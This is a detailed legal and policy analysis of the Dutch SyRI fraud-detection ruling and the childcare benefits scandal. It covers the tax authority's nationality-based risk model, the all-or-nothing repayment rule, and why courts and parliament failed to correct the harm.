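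The State pointed out that the Central Appeals Tribunal had allowed agencies to link files to select people for checks. The Hague judges considered those cases different because they involved limited data and risk profiles based on objective criteria. They did not regard risk profiling as unlawful in itself. They set aside only Section 65 of the act and the rules specific to SyRI, and left in force Section 64, which lets agencies exchange data to combat fraud.

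### What the court left open

The claimants argued that a risk report was a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, because removing false positives was not meaningful human intervention. The State denied this and said that the exceptions to Article 22 would apply anyway. The court found that the reports significantly affected private life, but it did not decide whether they were solely automated decisions or whether an exception applied, because the law violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights in any case. The Court of Justice of the European Union later ruled on when a score itself counts as a decision.

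The court did not find that SyRI discriminated against anyone. Establishing that would have required knowing whom the model flagged and why. The State confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The claimants said that when officials search mainly in poor neighbourhoods, they find more irregularities there, which seems to confirm that those neighbourhoods need searching. The court held that targeting such districts is not always disproportionate, but it saw a risk that SyRI would make biased links based on income or immigration background, and it could not tell whether the State had done enough to prevent that.

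The court counted the failure to notify people against the law, but it did not rule that an authority must always notify everyone it screens or reports. It held more generally that people must reasonably be able to keep track of their personal data. Perhaps stronger safeguards elsewhere could make up for less notification.

The court also refused to order the State to disclose the risk models used in Eindhoven and Capelle, so the claimants won their case without seeing them. Of their claims, this one most resembled a demand for an explanation. The judges pointed them to a separate procedure under administrative law and said that the State did not have to disclose a model merely because the law behind it was unlawful. By contrast, the AERIUS ruling had required the government to publish its choices, data and assumptions.

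### What a right to check is worth

This is why some scholars think the ruling had limited immediate effects. An analysis published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the judgment reveals little about fraud detection in general and that a court might approve a similar system if the government were more open about it. On this view, the ruling struck down one badly designed law but gave residents no right to know why the State had selected them.

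Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021) make a more fundamental criticism in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*. They regard transparency mainly as a precondition for deciding whether the government may treat people in poor neighbourhoods as possible fraudsters at all. Debating indicators and models can distract from that question and make discrimination look like a technical fault. They also criticise the court for weighing the intrusion against the law's aims without first examining whether the law was clear enough to provide a legal basis for that intrusion. This, they argue, gave the secrecy some legitimacy by treating it as a defect that better safeguards could repair.

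They also question the legal method. The court used principles from EU law to interpret a convention that belongs to a different legal order, without fully explaining why. It could have applied the GDPR directly alongside Article 8, though that would have been more technical and might have required questions to the European court in Luxembourg.

The court settled so little because the State had withheld the information needed to assess either the law's intrusion or its benefit, and the judges had to weigh one against the other. The seriousness of the intrusion depended on which data the model used and how often it flagged innocent people, and the benefit depended on whether the indicators really pointed to fraud. To uphold the law, the judges would have had to take the State's word that it was proportionate, and the convention requires more protection against arbitrary interference than the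 State's word would give.

This answer is a convincing reason to strike down the law, but it does not give the people affected a right to an explanation. Appelman and colleagues read the judgment as requiring governments to tell people that a system has processed their data and what their risk scores are. That reading seems too strong, because the court demanded insight into the model "or at least" other legal safeguards to compensate for the lack of it. An independent auditor with confidential access might be such a safeguard. The woman with the mismatched allowance would then be better protected against a bad model, but she still would not know why an inspector had come to her door.

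### No appeal, and a new data-sharing law

Van Ark announced on 23 April 2020 that the State would not appeal, in Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020). No SyRI projects were running, and she would not consider new requests. She conceded that SyRI had not proved effective against fraud, and gave this as one reason for not appealing. But she wanted to develop a new instrument with better safeguards, and the agencies would continue their other risk-based checks and their cooperation in the steering group.

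After the ruling, the UWV began reviewing its own systems and many municipal councils started to question local equivalents, according to the Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory*. The association of municipalities warned its members to stop using a fraud scorecard for welfare recipients, but five kept using it, as the union FNV reported. The ruling did not bind them directly, because it concerned only the SyRI provisions.

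At about the same time, the government proposed the Data Processing by Partnerships Act (*Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden*, or WGS), which critics called "Super SyRI". The bill allowed public bodies, sometimes with private ones, to pool and analyse data, and it let the government add new partnerships by decree, including in social welfare. The groups that had won the SyRI case protested to the cabinet in May 2020 (SyRI-coalitie, *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden*, 2020). Appelman and colleagues argued that a framework law like this was hard to reconcile with the special responsibility the court had described, because parliament could not weigh each use of the technology in its own context. The Council of State had already advised in 2019 that separate laws for each field would be better.

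Parliament amended the bill substantially. The IT magazine Computable reported that the union FNV and the council representing benefit claimants still feared another benefits scandal, and that the data protection authority (AP) had objected to several drafts. Privacy-Web's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden WGS deel 1* reports that the Council of State concluded in a later opinion that the changes largely met its requirements. The Senate passed the bill on 18 June 2024.

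The act took effect on 1 March 2025 and covers four existing partnerships, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024). They deal with financial crime, unexplained wealth, organised crime and people with complex care and safety problems. None is specifically about welfare fraud. According to a parliamentary paper on the bill (Tweede Kamer, 2020), Article 1.8 contained general safeguards and Article 1.9 contained special ones for automated data analysis. Computable reports that people receive a notice when the organisations exchange their data, which would go well beyond what the SyRI law required.

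Another act, Staatsblad's *Wet van 26 juni 2024* (2024), ensures that parliament has a say over new partnerships. The government's proposal for that act, described in Staatscourant (2023), allows the minister to arrange data processing for a new partnership only in urgent situations.

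## Childcare benefits: a risk model and decisions without usable reasons

Unlike most people whom SyRI screened, the parents in the childcare benefits scandal received a decision. The tax authority stopped their benefit, reclaimed what it had already paid and told them they could object, but for years they had almost no chance of winning. Many fell into debt, some lost their homes, and in January 2021 the cabinet resigned over the affair.

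The large debts came from the way officials applied the law, and many parents came under suspicion through investigations that officials ran by hand. The tax authority also used a self-learning risk model that gave foreign parents higher scores, and people often wrongly blame this algorithm for everything that happened.

### How a small error became a debt for a whole year

The state reimburses part of what working or studying parents pay for registered childcare. The scheme dates from 2005, and a division of the tax authority called Toeslagen ("benefits") runs it. About 583,000 households were receiving the benefit in July 2020, when the data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, AP) published its investigation, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The reimbursement depends mainly on income. Low-income families can get back up to 96% of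 their costs and high-income families 33.3%, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

Toeslagen pays in advance. Parents apply for costs they have just incurred or expect to incur, and the first payment is due within eight weeks, which leaves little time for checks. Toeslagen calculates the final amount later and reclaims any excess. Parliament chose this design so that parents would not have to wait for their money, but it also meant that a mistake could go unnoticed while the payments added up.

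Toeslagen then applied what officials called the all-or-nothing approach. If the childcare contract lacked a signature, or a parent had paid her share of the costs late or only in part, Toeslagen could reclaim the whole benefit.

For example, a hypothetical single mother on a low income owes a childminder €1,250 a month, or €15,000 a year. The benefit covers 96% of this, so she receives €1,200 a month and must add €50 herself. For three months she doesn't pay the €50, so she pays €14,850 over the year.

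| | Reduced in proportion | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Costs she paid | €14,850 | €14,850 |
| Benefit she may keep | €14,256 | €0 |
| Advance she received | €14,400 | €14,400 |
| Debt | €144 | €14,400 |

She is €150 short and owes almost a hundred times that amount. She has already spent the money on the childminder. If she made the same mistake two years running, she would owe €28,800. A high-income family with the same childcare bill would have received about €5,000 a year, so it could owe no more than that for each year. Parents with the lowest incomes received the largest benefits and therefore had the most to repay under the rule.

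As early as August 2013, civil servants at the social affairs ministry pointed out that full repayment was a heavy punishment for parents who had not known anything was wrong, according to *Ongekend onrecht* (Tweede Kamer, 2020), a report by a committee of the lower house of parliament. The committee blamed parliament and the government for passing a very harsh law without a hardship clause, but it also found that the law did not compel Toeslagen to apply the rules so strictly. The administrative courts accepted this strict approach until October 2019.

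### The label that ruled out instalments

A parent with a debt of €14,400 would normally ask to pay in instalments. Over two years, the mother in the example would pay €600 a month. Toeslagen refused such a plan to parents it had labelled as acting with "intent or gross negligence" (*opzet/grove schuld*), so they had to pay everything at once.

The words suggest that someone had examined the parent's conduct. But according to Amnesty International, officials gave the label by default to parents whom they already regarded as fraudsters and who had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000. They used the €3,000 limit to process thousands of payment plan requests more quickly.

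The mother in the example is over both limits because her low income made her benefit large and the all-or-nothing approach turned all of it into debt. Explaining that she had forgotten three payments would not have helped, because the label did not depend on her intentions.

### What the risk model did

When a parent applied or reported a change, software calculated the benefit and prepared a draft decision. Once a month the system turned the waiting drafts into formal decisions and arranged the payments. Before that happened, Toeslagen held some drafts back for an official to examine. From 2013 it chose many of these with its risk classification model.

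The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could establish how the model worked because it had powers the parents lacked. It demanded documents four times, inspected two offices, questioned staff and obtained eight versions of the scorecard behind the model, dating from March 2016 to April 2019.

Toeslagen trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The resulting scorecard assigned points for each of several dozen indicators, and the model used it to score every application from 0 to 1. An application scored high only if several indicators raised its score. The known indicators include the distance from home to childcare, the number of children, and whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

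The AP received two descriptions of how applications were then selected for checking. In one, the 100 highest-scoring applications went to officials. In the other, officials in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8 and added the highest-scoring ones below that.

The official who opened a selected file could not see which indicators had raised the score. They could examine the data, phone the parent, ask for documents or invite her to an office. Toeslagen held the payment during the check and, if the official approved the application, paid the benefit with any arrears. If the check took three months, the mother in the example would have to find €3,600 for the childminder before the money came. On a low income, she might lose her childcare place and then her job, even though her application was correct.

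Hiding the indicators may have had one advantage, since an official who does not know that nationality raised a score cannot be swayed by it. But that official also cannot ask a precise question. If the distance to the childminder caused the high score, one phone call might settle the matter. Without knowing this, the official has to check the whole application and will tend to ask for all the paperwork.

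The training examples distinguished correct applications from incorrect ones, so a high score indicated a likely error but did not show whether the parent had meant to deceive.

### Dutch nationality, yes or no

The nationality indicator counted anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, even if they also held another nationality. It counted everyone else as non-Dutch, which raised their score whichever country they came from. On the May 2018 scorecard, the difference was nine points. The AP published only that line of the scorecard, so outsiders cannot tell how much nine points mattered compared with the other indicators.

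The AP could confirm the indicator's use only from March 2016 to October 2018, because Toeslagen had not documented earlier training. The tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013. It removed the indicator when retraining showed that nationality no longer helped to predict errors, and did not give fairness as a reason.

Toeslagen had a legitimate reason to record nationality, because foreign parents are entitled to the benefit only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully. But the indicator was a poor test of lawful residence. A French mother registered in Utrecht and a Ghanaian father with a valid residence permit were both entitled to the benefit, yet both received a higher score than a Dutch applicant with the same details. The AP pointed out that Toeslagen could have combined nationality with registration and residence status. Because this less intrusive option existed,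 the AP found the indicator unnecessary, and therefore unlawful and discriminatory.

The AP identified a greater chance of a manual check as the disadvantage, and did not need to show that any check had led to a wrong decision. The Hague court had been unable to decide whether SyRI discriminated, because the State withheld the model. The AP could answer that question for the childcare benefits risk model because it had the scorecards.

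Amnesty International goes further and calls the use of the model racial profiling. It argues that people understand ethnicity to include nationality, and that the indicator shows its makers linked foreign origin with fraud. The government replied that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rightly rejected this, since the scorecard gave points based on citizenship. But the AP had found no evidence that Toeslagen intended to distinguish by race or ethnic origin, or could have foreseen that effect. The model scored a Belgian and a Ghanaian alike, and a Dutch citizen of Ghanaian descent as Dutch. That supports the finding of discrimination by nationality better than the finding of racial profiling by the model. Amnesty has stronger evidence of racial profiling in the officials' manual work, which included a reference to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean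 nest".

### Investigations of whole groups

In 2013 the tax authority also set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), a team to find people who organised fraud for others. Politicians had been pressing for tougher enforcement the year before the model and the team were fully operating, and the pressure grew after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

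The team often investigated childcare organisations. An investigation began with a tip, for example from the police or the municipal health service, that a childminder had too many children or that an agency's hours were inconsistent. Officials then ran a database search on the parents involved and summarised the results, including the parents' nationalities. Every two weeks, staff discussed what to do next. They had no fixed policy for this and relied mainly on experience.

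According to the tax authority, the team sometimes looked up the parents' risk scores to see whether many were high, but did not use the model to choose its cases. Parents came under investigation because of the childcare agency they used.

Twice in 2014, officials searched by nationality alone. In the first case, other tax officials had noticed false claims for charitable gifts in the tax returns of 120 to 150 people. The returns were sent from an internet address linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. In response, Toeslagen retrieved data on all 6,047 Ghanaian nationals who had applied for childcare benefit since the start of 2013. Its own analysis found no clear link between nationality and abuse. In the second, Toeslagen retrieved data on 363 Bulgarian applicants after two citizen service numbers from an old fraud case became active again. It considered 246 of the applicants risky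 and decided to summon them to an office by letter.

The AP concluded that these searches, too, were discriminatory. It found no sign that information about nationality had ever helped to uncover organised fraud.

The worst harm to parents in these investigations came when officials treated a suspicion about an agency as a suspicion about everyone who used it. Tax officials called this the "80/20" approach. The Tweede Kamer committee describes it as accepting the risk of acting against honest parents, who then had no way out. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on 232 families in one such case, CAF 11, whose benefit Toeslagen had stopped and reclaimed. He found that the tax authority had put them in an impossible position for a long time. In November 2019 a government advisory committee called the authority's method in that case institutionally biased.

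The owner of a daycare centre in Almere complained after half of its parents had lost their benefit. Almost all of them were of foreign origin, Nextens reported. The complaint was one of those that led to the AP's investigation, though it does not by itself show how officials selected the parents.

### How much harm came from the model

The first reason to doubt that the model caused most of the harm is that some of it came before the model. Jaap Uijlenbroek, who headed the tax authority from 2017 to 2020, told parliament that many parents got into trouble between 2010 and 2015, some with debts of tens of thousands of euros (Uijlenbroek (2020), in *Schriftelijke verklaring van J.J.M. Uijlenbroek*). The model came into use only in 2013. Parliament had already debated the treatment of parents at one childcare agency, De Appelbloesem, in 2010 and 2011.

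If the model sent 100 applications a month to officials, it would have sent about 8,400 from the start of 2013 to the end of 2019, and about 3,100 while the documented nationality indicator was in use. Officials presumably approved many of them. By comparison, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims by June 2021. The comparison is rough, because the rule about scores above 0.8 may have led to more checks and some of those parents may not have qualified. The AP did not count the parents affected by the model and reported only the period of its use.

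The immediate effect of a high score was also limited to a delayed payment and, usually, a request for documents. Amnesty's summary says that parents whom the model selected "had their benefits suspended". That is true of these payments, but readers could easily confuse it with the stops and reclaims in the group investigations.

Still, if an official checked the mother in the example because of her score and noticed the missing €150, the all-or-nothing approach could turn that into a debt of €14,400. A Dutch mother with the same gap in her payments might avoid this debt because nobody opened her file. The model affected who ran this risk, but the size of the debt came from the all-or-nothing rule. Without that rule, the same check would have cost the mother in the example €144 and meant some weeks of waiting.

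*Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a second parliamentary inquiry by the House of Representatives, reached a similar view after 40 public hearings on fraud policy across social security. It concluded that unsubstantiated risk scores had made the harm worse but were one of several causes, including bad laws, spending cuts and the practice of treating mistakes as fraud. It also criticised the "business cases" that required enforcement to pay for itself. Such a requirement gives an authority a reason to prefer a debt of €14,400 to one of €144.

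### Reasons that parents could not use

Toeslagen could have told the mother in the example that her bank statements did not show the €50 payments for March, April and May. She might then have found proof of the payments, made them late or argued that €150 did not justify reclaiming a whole year. If Toeslagen told her only that she had not proved her costs, she would have nothing specific to answer and would probably send the same statements again.

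Parents were often in this second position. Amnesty International, citing the ombudsman and the parliamentary committee, writes that parents who asked what information was wrong or what evidence was missing frequently got no answer, and that the tax authority consistently refused to clarify its decisions. The duty to give reasons under the Awb applied to all these decisions. Explaining the risk model would not have repaired this failure, because parents needed to know which document was missing, and that information was in their own files.

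Those files were unreliable too. The Tweede Kamer committee found that in several instances the government had chosen what to disclose to parliament, to people requesting documents or in court files based on the legal or political outcome it wanted. It provided information late, in part or not at all. Officials also applied an exception for their "personal policy views" too broadly. A parent whose lawyer received an incomplete file could not point to the missing pages because she did not know they existed.

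Procedures dragged on for years, according to Amnesty. Objecting did not suspend the decision, so parents could owe the full amount throughout.

In group investigations, parents would also have needed to know what Toeslagen suspected their childcare agency of. If a tip alleged false hours, a parent could have produced her own records of when her child was in care. Without knowing what the tip alleged, she had to prove that everything about her childcare was in order.

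Even the AP had trouble getting answers. In July 2017 the tax authority told it in writing that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In May 2018 the benefits system contained records of 1.4 million people with more than one nationality, and in April 2019 the director of Toeslagen admitted that the 2017 statement had been partly wrong and partly incomplete. An employee had also deleted the monthly searches by nationality, citing data protection rules, so the AP could not establish how long the searches had continued. As with SyRI, deleting personal data protected privacy but also destroyed the evidence of how officials had used the data.

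### Did an official make the decision?

The AP found that Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, did not apply to the risk model, because an official examined every selected application. This is reasonable for the final decision, since the official looked at the documents and could approve the benefit whatever the score. But payment stopped before the official opened the file, and the delay alone could be serious for a family that depends on €1,200 a month.

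The AP also accepted that Toeslagen could award and refuse benefits without human involvement. These decisions applied fixed legal criteria to each applicant's details, so the Dutch exception for automated decisions without profiling covered them. The AP considered parents' interests sufficiently protected because parents could object and appeal. Those safeguards may be enough for an ordinary calculation error, but when the AP wrote this in July 2020, it was already clear that they had failed many parents for years.

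On 25 November 2021 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) fined the Minister of Finance a total of €2.75 million for keeping the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, using nationality in the model and using it to look for organised fraud (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). The minister admitted all three violations. The explanation given for using nationality as an indicator was that earlier checks had suggested it. If officials had checked foreign parents more often to begin with, they would have found more of those parents' mistakes, and the training examples would have made foreign applicants look riskier than they were.

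### What parliament and Amnesty wanted changed

A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and senior officials under oath about the period from 2013 to November 2019. Its report of 17 December 2020, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law and held the legislature, the tax authority and the administrative courts responsible. Parliament had excluded blacklists and risk profiles using nationality from the committee's assignment, partly because the AP was already investigating nationality. The report's emphasis on the group approach, the all-or-nothing approach and the label therefore does not show that the model was harmless.

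Amnesty focused instead on the risk model, which it called a small but underreported part of the scandal. It relied mainly on the AP's findings, parliamentary documents and two exchanges of letters with the government. It asked the government to ban self-learning algorithms from decisions with legal effect and to give people meaningful information about decisions even when an official was involved. The second proposal would close a gap, because the GDPR's clearest duty to explain the logic covers only solely automated decisions. For most of these parents, though, a letter naming the missing payment would have mattered more than an explanation of the model.

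### Compensation

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021, 19,000 of the 42,000 parents who had come forward had received that amount, or more if their losses were greater. The government also arranged payments for about 70,000 children. These figures date from early in the recovery operation, and the 42,000 includes parents whose claims officials had not yet assessed.

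For the mother in the example, €30,000 would cover two years of reclaims but not three, which would come to €43,200 before any costs of eviction or lost work. She would then have to prove her further losses to the government in another complicated procedure. Amnesty reported that changing political demands and poor cooperation between authorities were delaying payments, and that some parents would have to wait years.

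Amnesty also wanted separate compensation for parents whom the model had selected partly because of their nationality. To claim it, a parent would need to know that the model had selected her file and how many points her nationality had added. The official who handled the file at the time could not have told her this.

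## Childcare benefits in court: why appeals did not correct the decisions

Parents whose objections failed could appeal to a district court and then to the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes. The Council of State ruled on 1,591 childcare benefit cases between 2008 and 2020, according to Raad van State's *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), the court's review of its own record. In about 1,000 of them, Toeslagen had set a parent's benefit to zero. Parents won on some points, but the court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

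Many parents dropped out earlier. Toeslagen rarely held a hearing when a parent objected, and the state did not subsidise a lawyer at that stage. A striking number then went to court without a lawyer. District courts had to dismiss many appeals without looking at the decision, because parents struggled to meet requirements such as paying the court fee on time. Parents withdrew 21.2% of appeals before the hearing and another 5.1% at the hearing or later. These figures shocked Schuurmans (2021), a professor of administrative law at Leiden, although some parents may have withdrawn because Toeslagen gave in.

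A parent also had to challenge several decisions, because Toeslagen made separate ones for each year about the advance, the entitlement, the repayment and any payment plan. If she left one of them unchallenged, the courts treated it as lawful from then on.

### Two steps to full repayment

The Childcare Act required parents to pay part of the costs themselves, to have a valid contract and to account for the money they received. It did not say what should happen if a parent met these requirements only in part. Toeslagen read the act as giving no benefit for a year unless the parent could prove that she had paid all of that year's costs. It then applied Article 26 of the general act on income-related benefits, which made the parent "owe the entire amount of the recovery" if a revision produced a sum to reclaim (translation from the Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens*,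 2021). A parent without that proof therefore lost the whole benefit and had to repay the whole advance, and nobody considered the size of the mistake at either step.

The Council of State accepted this in 2011 and 2012, in cases where parents could prove nothing or almost nothing. One ruling, in August 2011, concerned parents who could account for €1,600 of €60,000. The judges gave little reasoning beyond citing the articles. In 2021, they said they had given weight to how the provisions fitted together, the need to protect public money from fraud, and parliament's deliberate choice not to include a hardship clause for the entitlement to benefit.

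Before parliament passed the law, the advisory division of the same Council of State had warned that a scheme on this scale needed a hardship clause. The government disagreed, and the lower house voted down amendments to add one. The Council for the Judiciary, which represents the courts, had pointed out that such a clause could lead to frequent appeals.

When parents had paid most of the costs but not their own share, the court also reasoned that Parliament wanted parents to contribute and that a parent who skipped her share was getting free childcare. Toeslagen argued that it caught few parents who didn't pay their share, so reclaiming only that share would leave parents with no financial reason to pay it. This is an argument for a penalty, but the judges did not examine these repayments as they would a fine. Dutch administrative judges examine fines closely and may set the amount themselves.

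### Smaller mistakes, the same repayment

From 2012, Toeslagen usually paid the childcare organisation directly, so parents mainly had to prove that they had paid their own share. The gaps in their evidence therefore became smaller over the years, but the rule stayed the same. In a January 2018 case that critics often cite, a parent who had received €17,061 could not account for €190, about 1% of the total, and had to repay thousands of euros.

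The district court of Rotterdam had already been reducing repayments in proportion to the mistake. It also wrote to the Council of State about the problem, and judges from both courts discussed the letter at an informal meeting in February 2014. The Council of State never answered the letter and did not address Rotterdam's arguments in its judgments. Its judges and lawyers debated the strict approach at length in 2014 and again in 2016, and kept it both times.

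Human rights arguments did not help either. In July 2018 a mother of two argued that the repayment violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court found no interference with her private or family life (ruling discussed in Barkhuysen and Van Emmerik, 2019). Eighteen months later, the court in The Hague used the same article to strike down the SyRI law.

The Council of State did soften the approach in limited ways. In 2016 it limited repayments to the previous five years and told Toeslagen to ignore rounding differences. In March 2017 it ruled for parents in the CAF 11 group investigation because Toeslagen had stopped their payments abruptly and without due care. From 2015 it also helped the parties settle about 100 cases, for example through a more favourable decision or a payment plan from Toeslagen. Some judges often tried to reach a settlement and others never did,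 so a parent's chances depended partly on who heard her case. The court neither recorded nor published the settlements, so other parents could not cite them and the district courts did not know about them.

### The change of 23 October 2019

On 23 October 2019 the court abandoned the all-or-nothing approach in two judgments. One reinterpreted the Childcare Act so that Toeslagen could base the benefit on the costs a parent had proved. The other required Toeslagen to weigh the interests involved before deciding on repayment (Drahmann and Jongkind, 2020). Both judgments relied on Article 3:4 of the Awb, which forbids consequences that are disproportionate to a decision's aims. The court had previously held that the benefit laws did not allow it to apply that article, but it now interpreted the same provisions to allow this.

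A decree in Staatscourant (2019) illustrates the effect. A childcare organisation charges €10,000 for the year, and the parent receives 90% of that, or €9,000, in advance. She pays the organisation only €9,500. Toeslagen now calculates the benefit as 90% of €9,500, or €8,550, so she repays €450 instead of the €9,000 she would have repaid under the old approach.

The government had meanwhile told the Tweede Kamer that it also wanted to end the all-or-nothing approach. Parents who had lost earlier could ask Toeslagen to revise their cases. The district courts of Rotterdam and Overijssel later held that the State had acted unlawfully in several old decisions, because it could not show that Toeslagen had considered proportionality enough. The government told the Tweede Kamer that it accepted the Rotterdam judgment but not all of the Overijssel judgment.

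An earlier change would not have helped everyone equally. Parents with no proof would still have had to repay the whole benefit. The court arbitrarily chose eight examples from cases with partial proof, in which parents could not account for between 14% and 80% of the benefit, so many would still have faced a large debt. Parents who had fallen short only on their own contribution would have gained most. Some strict conditions also remained. In September 2020, in a case annotated by Drahmann and Jongkind (2021), the court held that one article of the Childcare Act still allowed no exceptions to its requirements.

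### The risk model never came up

According to the Council of State, the use of risk profiles and nationality did not come to light in the appeals it heard, and parents did not complain about it. They could hardly have done so, because the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) published its findings only in July 2020, nine months after the court had changed its approach.

Under the old approach, parents might still have lost their appeals if they had known about the model. If a parent could not prove €190 of her costs, how her file had reached an official did not change that. Even if she could prove that the model had discriminated against her, she would have needed a judge willing to let the unlawful selection affect her debt.

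*Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (DutchNews.nl, 2021) reports that in November 2021 the head of the AP accused the court itself of discrimination. The court had applied its strict rule uniformly, but judges who saw one file at a time could not tell whether officials checked foreign parents more often.

### What the courts admitted

The district courts published their own review, *Recht vinden bij de rechtbank*, in October 2021. Judges recalled that in the early years they had seen little reason to doubt Toeslagen. Many parents had no proof of payment and no written contract, and several courts saw strong signs that some were deliberately abusing the scheme. Most judges could not see what happened to a family afterwards and did not know, for instance, that Toeslagen often ignored the minimum income that debt collectors must leave people to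 live on. The district courts wanted better exchanges with the appeal court. They also listed other areas where judges found the law too harsh, including welfare and decisions by the student finance agency DUO.

In November 2021 the Council of State went further, concluding that it could and should have changed course earlier, and it apologised to the parents. It compared its reading of the law to a fish trap of its own making, because once it had decided that the law left no room for proportionality, it could not apply that principle without overturning its own case law. Van Ettekoven, the president of its judicial division, had written in January 2021 that the court had treated the law as mandatory until 2019. Some of its judges and lawyers said that colleagues had stressed consistency so strongly that it was hard to raise doubts about a case's outcome.

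The court also said that Toeslagen had misinformed it. When judges asked what a repayment would mean for a family, its representatives routinely replied that parents could pay in 24 monthly instalments, adjusted to their means, and that Toeslagen would not collect the rest. This arrangement excluded only parents guilty of "intent or gross negligence". But Toeslagen left certain debts out when it calculated what a family could afford, so some parents with a payment plan still faced forced collection. Disputes about collection went to the civil courts, and the administrative judges seldom saw the results.

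The court's working groups recommended that judges check whether the case file is complete and ask how an authority will carry out its decision and how this will affect the person. They wanted judges and staff to be able to press a "stop button" when settled case law produces an unjust result. The court also planned to register settlements and to set out the arguments for and against in more of its judgments.

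The court did this research itself, and an external committee that supervised it could not tell how hard the interviewers had pressed the people they interviewed. The committee had urged the court to examine whether its own culture had contributed to the delay, but the interviews gave no clear answer.

### Two outside assessments

The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, examined the affair at the lower house's request. Its members questioned officials, judges, lawyers and journalists online for two days in June 2021. They relied heavily on a translation of *Ongekend onrecht* and said they could not establish what had caused what.

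The commission found that parents had great difficulty getting an explanation. They could complain only through a call centre, and it seems that from 2013 staff had instructions not to help them. In a footnote, the commission added that Toeslagen had apparently kept general instructions out of the files it sent to the courts. The Council of State wrote that it found no such withholding in the appeals it heard, although parents and lawyers had told it that documents they had submitted were missing from the file.

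The strict case law had lasted about eight years before the change of course, which the Venice Commission judged to have come too late. The commission proposed a channel through which judges could alert the government and parliament to laws that cause systemic problems. It also suggested that the government consider amending the ban on reviewing Acts of Parliament against the constitution, a ban that Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Review in Sight* (2021) calls one of the hallmarks of the Dutch constitution. Overall, the commission called the failings serious and systemic but thought that the rule of law had eventually worked, according to the Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021).

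Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, studied how parliament and the courts failed to restrain Toeslagen, using the benefit laws, their explanatory memoranda, parliamentary debates, official inquiries and earlier legal research. Bouwmeester looked for failures when parliament made the law, when it supervised the government and when judges reviewed decisions. For each stage, Bouwmeester examined whether people were protected and whether the government received useful feedback.

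The most valuable finding is that appeals reinforced Toeslagen's practice of demanding full repayment. Every time the Council of State upheld a full repayment, it confirmed to Toeslagen that the law required one, which gave Toeslagen even less reason to reconsider. Bouwmeester also attributes the courts' failure partly to a Dutch tradition of deferring to parliament.

Bouwmeester's study concludes that judges often failed to consider fully the financial disaster facing parents, but a study of documents cannot show what a judge knew at a particular hearing. It is clearer about parliament, where for years only a few members acted on the ombudsman's warnings. Bouwmeester also describes the whole fraud policy as based on a risk-detection algorithm. This gives the algorithm a larger role than the AP's findings support, but the analysis of the courts hardly depends on that description.

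### *Blind voor mens en recht*

The lower house set up this wider inquiry into fraud policy in February 2022 to find out how the scandal could have happened. The committee also examined discriminatory risk profiles, data sharing and the role of the house itself. Its witnesses included Cooijmans, a judge who handled childcare benefit cases in Rotterdam from 2012 to 2016. The chair opened the hearing by saying that the committee had to respect the secrecy of judges' deliberations (Tweede Kamer, 2023). That secrecy limits what any inquiry can learn about why judges ruled as they did. Eight members drafted the conclusions, and the three who remained after the November 2023 election completed the report.

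The House of Representatives committee blamed all three branches of government. It found that the legislature had passed poor laws and limited access to justice, and that the executive had been oblivious to what its decisions did to people. It judged the administrative courts more harshly than the Council of State had judged itself, finding that they had ignored devastating results "which they were aware of".

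The committee recommended a nationwide legal support network, higher fees for legal-aid lawyers and looser criteria for subsidised aid. On data and profiling, it recommended better knowledge of the risks, safeguards for citizens, a larger budget for the AP and legal accountability for discrimination by the government. It also wanted judges to be able to test laws against the constitution, and the judicial division of the Council of State to move to the ordinary judiciary. The recommendations listed in its English summary include no separate item on giving reasons. The closest is a right to personal contact with the government, which would at least give parents someone to ask for reasons.

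The lower house endorsed the report and its recommendations before the summer of 2024 and debated the government's response about six months later. In a speech included in Tweede Kamer's *Rapport parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening*, one member urged colleagues to demand a better response that did justice to the parents. The most far-reaching proposals need more than the house's support. Constitutional review, for instance, requires a constitutional amendment, which parliament must approve twice, with an election in between.

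### Too little information or too much deference

The Council of State and the inquiry disagree about how much the judges knew. Both had reasons to favour their own version. A court that reviews itself may stress how others misled it, and members of parliament may want to share the blame for a law that parliament passed. But the inquiry criticised parliament severely, and the court's own report contains much of the evidence against the court.

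The judges could see the disproportion even without the information they lacked about debt collection. A case file normally showed the amount a parent could not prove and the amount Toeslagen wanted back. Rotterdam's judges worked with the same law and the same kind of files, and they reduced the repayments. The settlements also suggest that some judges on the Council of State had noticed that the usual outcome was unfair. When the Council of State finally changed course, it cited the many cases it had already heard and reports by the ombudsman and a government advisory council. The most important of these reports dated from 2016 and 2017.

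Judges' deference to a harsh reading of the law is therefore a better explanation than ignorance for the failure of appeals. The false reassurance about payment plans probably made it easier for judges to defer. A judge who believes that a family will pay what it can afford for two years and then owe nothing more has less reason to reopen settled case law.
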